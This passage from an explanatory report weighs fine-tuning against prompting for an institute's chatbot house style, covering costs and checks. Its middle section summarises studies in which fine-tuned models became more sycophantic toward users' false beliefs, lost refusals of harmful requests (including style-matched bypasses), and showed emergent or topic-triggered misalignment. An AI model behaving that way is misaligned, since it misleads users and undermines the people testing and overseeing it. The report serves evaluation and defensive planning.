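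Training on a narrow task worked better. After the researchers trained a model on 6,000 generated questions and answers similar to those in one factual test, its score on that test rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. So imitation can teach a specific skill, but a few thousand well-written answers can't give a model the knowledge that a larger one learned in pretraining.

The institute faces this problem if it trains a small model on a large model's answers. Readers may trust the small model more because it writes well. The tone-of-voice study checked content by measuring semantic similarity to a reference answer, but this is a poor safeguard because a wrong answer in the right style can score high.

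The training answers may also contain facts that are new to the model. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and, after learning them, produce more false claims. An institute's own survey results are likely to be unfamiliar. Each training example should therefore include the passage its answer draws on, so that the model learns to take facts from the supplied text.

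Fine-tuning a model on answers rewritten in a different tone can make it less accurate, even when the content of the answers stays the same. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer in tone without changing the facts. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

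The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four tests, which covered medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points. It grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

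The researchers also trained three of the models on "cold" replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. So training for warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the increase in errors. One possible explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and models learn the two habits together.

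This is good news for the institute, because its plain tone is closer to the cold style. An organisation that wants a friendly chatbot has more reason to worry, and prompting doesn't avoid the problem entirely. When Ibrahim and colleagues put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead, accuracy also tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. The largest were 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, both when users stated false beliefs.

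Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and a maths test, except that the 8B Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The editors should therefore include questions that contain a mistake, such as "I read that your survey covered sixty towns. Which was the most expensive?", and check that the tuned model still corrects the reader.

### Refusals and wider conduct

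Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's earlier training to refuse harmful requests, even if the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues first reported this problem in 2023. Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models for it (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026). In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

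General collections of instructions and answers weakened refusals the most. With LoRA, 1,600 examples from Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 34% to 59% after LoRA training on general instructions, and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning.

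The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but training had weakened the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk, and it shrank most in the models that complied most.

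Repeated training runs with the same model and data differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The institute therefore has to test the version it will deploy, and test again after every retraining.

It's hard to say whether a house style would behave more like Alpaca or like the exam questions. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a house style, using harmless examples in particular styles. The researchers put phrases such as "Create a list to" or "Write a news story to" in front of 10,000 ordinary instructions and trained models on the matching answers. They then made harmful requests in the same style. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of harmful requests that succeeded. The second and fourth columns of figures come from training that also included 50 refusals of harmful requests, written in the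 matching style.

| Trained style | Llama 3.1 8B | With 50 refusals | Gemma 3 12B | With 50 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.6 | +7.5 | −3.8 |
| Poem | +39.4 | −1.5 | +28.2 | −0.6 |
| News story | +34.2 | −8.2 | +1.6 | −14.1 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | −8.6 | +43.7 | −4.7 |

In a smaller experiment on Llama with 1,000 examples per style, refusals weakened most when the harmful request had the same style as the training data. Training on diverse styles weakened refusals least. The researchers suggest that a model trained on many harmless requests in one style learns to associate that style with harmlessness.

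The prompts in this study explicitly requested a style, but the institute's readers don't ask for the house style. The nearest equivalent would be a harmful request worded like an ordinary question about a publication, so the editors should test some of those as well as blunt harmful requests. They should also add a few dozen refusals in the house style to the training data, which takes little work. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately kept refusals in their training data, and their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did.

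Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior well beyond that task, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to write insecure code gave illegal recommendations and expressed disturbing views on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice in various fields, but not after training it on good advice in the same fields. This suggests that training on a house style should be safe as long as the answers in the training examples are sound.

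*Position* (2026), however, reports misaligned answers from a model trained on harmless data about aesthetic preferences. Of 918 coherent answers to open-ended questions, 54 (5.9%) met the criteria for misalignment, a rate similar to those in earlier studies that used deliberately bad data. The paper does not settle the cause, but general damage to the model is one possibility. An LLM judge scored the answers, so the editors would benefit from reading any that their own judge flags.

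Such a problem may appear only on certain subjects. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on mostly normal recipes, plus some poisonous ones for fish, seemed fine on standard questions but misbehaved when a question mentioned fish or the sea. A test of general behavior should therefore include questions that resemble the training data. For the institute, those would be open-ended questions about housing or transport, such as what a city should do about rising rents.

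### Which effects to expect

The table sorts the effects by how consistently the studies found them.

| Effect of fine-tuning | How consistent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the trained style | Reliable, given enough data and suitable settings | The tone-of-voice and literary-style studies |
| Makes answers to the same prompt more alike | Reliable | 11 of 12 comparisons by Klypa and Cherednichenko |
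| Weakens obedience to other instructions | Sometimes, mainly when the examples are all alike | Large losses in all six settings of Shi and colleagues, mostly prevented by replay; loss of steerability in Dierking and colleagues, for values |
| Reduces sensitivity to wording | Sometimes | Clear at 1.7B and 4B but not at 8B in Choi, for relevance judgements |
| Lowers skill in written answers | Sometimes | Losses of 28 to 36 points in Shi and colleagues; little change in maths in Ibrahim and colleagues |
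| Increases factual errors | Sometimes, depending on the tone | Warm but not cold training in Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Weakens refusals | Sometimes | 84 of 138 models in Cao and colleagues; prevented by 50 matching refusals in Xiao and colleagues |
| Causes broad misalignment | Sometimes with bad data; unclear with harmless data | None after good advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*; 5.9% of answers in *Position* |
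| Changes scores on multiple-choice knowledge exams | Hardly at all | Within 3 points in Shi and colleagues; one exception among five models in Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Gives a small model a larger one's general knowledge | Not at all | No gain on any benchmark from broad imitation in Gudibande and colleagues |
| Removes the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests | Not at all | Intact at the end of the request in all 138 models in Cao and colleagues |

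## Choosing and combining the methods

Fewer vendors offer fine-tuning in December 2026 than a year earlier, and that alone may determine which method some developers use.

### Who still offers fine-tuning

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it also closed it to those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

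OpenAI is about to retire the three models listed in its guide to SFT: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The first two shut down on 14 January 2027 along with their tuned versions, so a model trained in the last days of the fine-tuning service could run for little more than a week. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives an end date of 23 October 2026 for tuned versions of nano and lists an untuned model, GPT-5.4 nano, as the recommended replacement.

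OpenAI told developers by email that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because its newer models are "much better at following instructions and formats" than earlier ones (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). It added that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning.

Google is still expanding its tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce general availability of SFT for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. Google also offers managed tuning of open-weight models, including Gemma 4, and reinforcement learning for two older Gemini models, with a reward function that the developer writes. The institute could use its rule checkers as the reward, but it would also have to reward good content, because training on checkable rules alone made Tülu 3's answers worse.

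On Amazon Bedrock, developers can fine-tune Amazon's Nova models, several Llama 3 models and one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Shankaran, the founder of CallSphere, reports that Anthropic's own API doesn't offer fine-tuning.

Developers can also download an open-weight model and train a LoRA correction on their own or rented computers. They then have to run the model themselves, but no vendor can retire it.

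### The price of sending a prompt

A developer who sends a 2,000-token system prompt with each of a million requests uses two billion input tokens on the prompt alone. The table shows what those tokens cost at OpenAI's rates from autumn 2026. The last column gives the cost if every request benefits from prompt caching, in which the vendor saves its computations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text.

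| Model | Price per million input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $4,000 | $200 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $2,000 | $100 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $200 | $20 |

The real bill will be somewhat higher because the vendor also charges for saving the text. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price for this and keeps the saved text for at least 30 minutes after its last use. If OpenAI had to save the prompt again for 5% of the million requests to GPT-6.2 Sol, the total would be $440.

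Developers should measure how often caching works. In July 2026, a user reported in *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* that requests with the same long opening but different final messages never reused any cached text. In the example above, this failure would raise the cost from $4,000 to $5,000, because the developer would pay the higher rate for saving text to the cache on every request.

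Short prompts don't qualify for caching. The minimum is 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's recent models and 4,096 on Google's Gemini 4. The institute's sample prompt has only about 200 tokens, including the passage on what readers may change. Sending it a million times to GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $400.

A longer prompt can therefore be cheaper. Let $L$ be the length of the short prompt, $M$ the minimum for caching, $N$ the number of requests, and $r$ and $w$ the prices of reading and saving cached text as multiples of the normal price. According to OpenAI's guide, lengthening the prompt to $M$ tokens saves money if

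$$L > M\left(r + \frac{w-r}{N}\right)$$

For GPT-6.2 Sol, $r$ is 0.05 and $w$ is 1.25, so with a million requests the threshold is about 51 tokens. Adding about 800 tokens of approved sample answers to the prompt would cut the institute's cost from $400 to about $102, or to $225 if 5% of requests had to save the prompt again. The samples would probably improve the tone as well.

At the institute's scale, none of this matters much. If its chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, the 200-token prompt costs $4 a month without caching.

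### The price of a tuned model

Training usually costs less than preparing the examples. Three passes over 1,000 examples of 3,200 tokens each, including the source passages, come to 9.6 million tokens, which would cost $240 at OpenAI's price of $25 per million for GPT-4.1. An editor who spends five minutes on each example needs 83 hours, which costs about $4,200 at $50 an hour. With testing, $5,000 is a reasonable guess for the whole project.

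The tuned model may also cost more to run. Google charges 1.5 times the base model's price for tuned models from Gemini 3 onwards, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. That surcharge applies to every token, while dropping the system prompt saves only the tokens in that prompt.

Suppose each request contains the 2,000-token prompt and 3,000 tokens of question and source passages, and each answer is 200 tokens long. From January 2027, Gemini 3.8 Flash will cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. eesel AI's *Gemini 3.8 Flash pricing* lists cached input at $0.15 per million tokens.

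| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cost of a million answers |
|---|---|
| With the prompt, no caching | $9,000 |
| With the prompt, cached | $6,300 |
| Tuned, no system prompt | $9,000 |

At these prices, the tuned model never earns back the $5,000. More generally, let $F$ be the cost of the project, $m$ the length of the prompt it replaces, $c_s$ the price paid for each prompt token, and $k$ the price of the tuned model as a multiple of the base price. If each request has $q$ other input tokens at price $c_{\text{in}}$ and $a$ output tokens at price $c_{\text{out}}$, the project pays for itself after

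$$N = \frac{F}{m\,c_s - (k-1)(q\,c_{\text{in}} + a\,c_{\text{out}})}$$

requests, provided the denominator is positive. Without the surcharge ($k = 1$), break-even would come after about 1.7 million requests if the alternative is an uncached prompt, and 16.7 million if the prompt is cached. At 10,000 answers a month, even the first would take almost 14 years.

Reasoning tokens could change the result, because Google bills them as output. If the prompted model reasoned for 500 tokens before each answer, a million answers would cost another $3,750. Google Cloud advised developers in 2025 to turn reasoning off or down for tuned models, which can do the trained task without it. But a developer can also try turning it down for the prompted model, since following a house style of five rules probably doesn't take much reasoning.

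Fine-tuning saves more money when it lets a small model replace an expensive one. GPT-6.2 Astra with a cached prompt would cost $32,800 for the same million answers. Replacing it with the tuned Gemini would save $23,800, and the project would break even after about 210,000 answers. Before fine-tuning, the developer should test whether a cheaper model can do the job with a prompt. GPT-6.2 Sol with a cached prompt would cost $8,200, less than the tuned Gemini.

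Developers who run their own model pay for the computer whether or not anyone is using it. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, the computer would cost about $1,440 a month, far more than the institute would spend on prompting a commercial model. Running its own model may be cheaper for a company with millions of requests, which can keep the computer busy.

### Costs that are not on the bill

Editors can change a rule in a prompt and rerun the compliance test in an afternoon. To change a rule they trained into the weights, such as switching citations from "Okafor (2019)" to "Okafor, 2019", they have to correct every training example, train again, and repeat the tests for side effects. Google lets developers continue training a tuned model on new examples, which shortens the training run, but they still have to edit the examples and repeat the tests.

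A new base model requires the same work. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1. The institute can reuse its training examples on another vendor's model, though it will have to find suitable training settings again. Prompts also need revising for new models, but the editors can see within a day whether an old prompt still works.

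Fine-tuning also delays upgrades, because the institute must retrain a tuned chatbot before moving it to a better model. A prompted chatbot can move as soon as the new model passes the tests.

### Checking answers and retrying

Code can check four of the five rules after the model has written an answer, and this works equally well with either method. When an answer fails, the software can run the model again. If one answer in ten failed and failures were independent, an answer and two retries would all fail 0.1% of the time (0.1³).

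Real failures are not independent, because a retry uses the same model, the same rules and the same question. A reader who asks for the steps in applying for a housing grant invites a list every time. A question about eight publications is hard to answer in 150 words on any attempt. If $p_x$ is the failure rate for question $x$, the share of questions that still fail after $r$ retries is the average of $p_x^{\,r+1}$ over all questions, which is at least as large as the average failure rate raised to the same power:

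$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[p_x^{\,r+1}\right] \ge \left(\mathbb{E}_x[p_x]\right)^{r+1}$$

Suppose that 90% of questions have a failure rate of 2% and the other 10% have a failure rate of 82%. The overall rate is still 10%, but after two retries 5.5% of questions have no acceptable answer, 55 times the 0.1% expected if every question had a 10% failure rate. The software would do better to change something between attempts, such as by telling the model what was wrong ("Your answer had 171 words; the limit is 150") and including the failed draft for it to revise.

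Repairs are often cheaper than retries, but they need some care:

- **Dashes.** Replacing a dash with a comma works in "three towns — all of them coastal — lost residents" but not in "the survey was small — it covered forty towns", where the comma would join two sentences. A small model can rewrite the one sentence, and code can then check it again.
- **Length.** Cutting the text at the 150th word leaves a broken sentence, and cutting at the last full stop may remove the qualification that made the answer accurate. The model should shorten its own draft.
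- **Lists.** Code can remove the markers, but the items may not read as prose without them, so this is also a job for a model.

The software also needs a fallback for when every attempt fails. The institute should show an answer of 158 words, since that is better than an apology, but it should withhold an answer that cites a publication it doesn't have.

If a product checks the whole answer before showing it, the reader can't watch it appear word by word. The wait is short for a 150-word answer, but a product that writes long reports may have to check each paragraph as it arrives.

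Editing a stored answer also prevents caching from the first changed token onwards. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's interface discards the model's saved reasoning after an edit to earlier parts of a conversation, which can lower the quality of later answers. The institute should therefore repair an answer once, before the conversation continues, rather than rewrite the whole history each time.

### Do better models make fine-tuning unnecessary?

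OpenAI says that, for most uses, they do. Sawers quotes two people who broadly agree. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, argues that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with good prompts, tools and quality control. Laurie Voss of Arize says that a few companies with their own machine-learning teams train models more than ever, while everyone else has moved on to improving the software around the model.

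These people have commercial interests. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems, and Sawers wrote his article for Tessl, which sells evaluation tools. The quoted part of OpenAI's email also contains no measurements. But the experiments on checkable rules support the same conclusion. With only a prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 followed ten rules at once in 94% of essays, and a checker can catch most of the failures.

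In Google's *Mastering Model Adaptation*, Brown (2026) argues for tuning, writing that developers moving from a prototype to a finished product often find the model less consistent than they need, for example in following a brand style guide. Google sells tuning, so this is no more neutral than OpenAI's email. *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, is more informative. In it, a developer of a live interview tool reports having exhausted prompting on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, and asks for permission to tune it for style. Better large models don't help this developer if they are too slow for a live conversation. This is only one case, and the developer may have missed a better prompt.

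Another objection is that models may not keep improving at what a style editor needs. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) argues that the big labs train their models for a handful of uses, inside the labs' own software, which makes the models less general. Its evidence is one programmer's struggle to get GPT to work properly in a different tool. But the argument fits the leading Claude models, which are among the best at coding but have middling IFBench scores.

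Advocates of prompting and advocates of fine-tuning mostly have different products in mind. The case for fine-tuning is now weak when a strong model is fast and cheap enough and the editors can write the rule down. It is much stronger for small models that must answer quickly or very often, and for a voice that nobody can describe. The literary-style study found a large advantage for tuned models with that kind of voice, but it's unclear how long the advantage will last because nobody has repeated the study with current models.

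### The five rules

For each of the institute's rules, the table gives the cheapest method that is likely to be good enough.

| Rule | Method | If that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| No em dashes | A ban in the prompt, and a search of each answer | A model rewrites the sentence |
| At most 150 words | A limit in the prompt, and a word count | The model shortens its draft, given the count |
| No bullet lists | A request for paragraphs, and a search for list markers | A model turns the list into prose |
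| Citations by author and year | The model cites passage numbers, and code prints the names | Reject sources that weren't supplied; check support separately |
| Plain tone | A description and several approved answers in the prompt | A revision step, then fine-tuning |

None of the first four rules justifies a training run. The model will probably break the word limit most often, but it should be able to fix most of these failures if it is given its draft and an exact word count. Constrained decoding could guarantee the format of the citations, but printing them from the institute's records is simpler.

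Tone is the only requirement here that might justify fine-tuning. The editors should first decide how many lapses they can accept, then read 200 answers from the best prompted version. If they reject four for tone, fine-tuning could improve little. If they reject 30, and further rounds of samples and revision don't help, a small fine-tuning trial makes sense. OpenAI's guide suggests starting with 50 good examples and rethinking the task or the prompt if they have no effect. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. The editors will already have most of these examples, because every answer they approved while testing the prompt can be used for training.

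If the institute fine-tunes, perhaps because it wants the founder's voice after all, it should still keep a short prompt and the code checks. The training can then focus on the voice, while the prompt holds the rules likely to change. The institute should test fine-tuning combined with a fixed output structure before relying on it. Google Cloud warned in 2025 that forcing a tuned Gemini model's output into such a structure can lower its quality, because the model had no such constraint during training.
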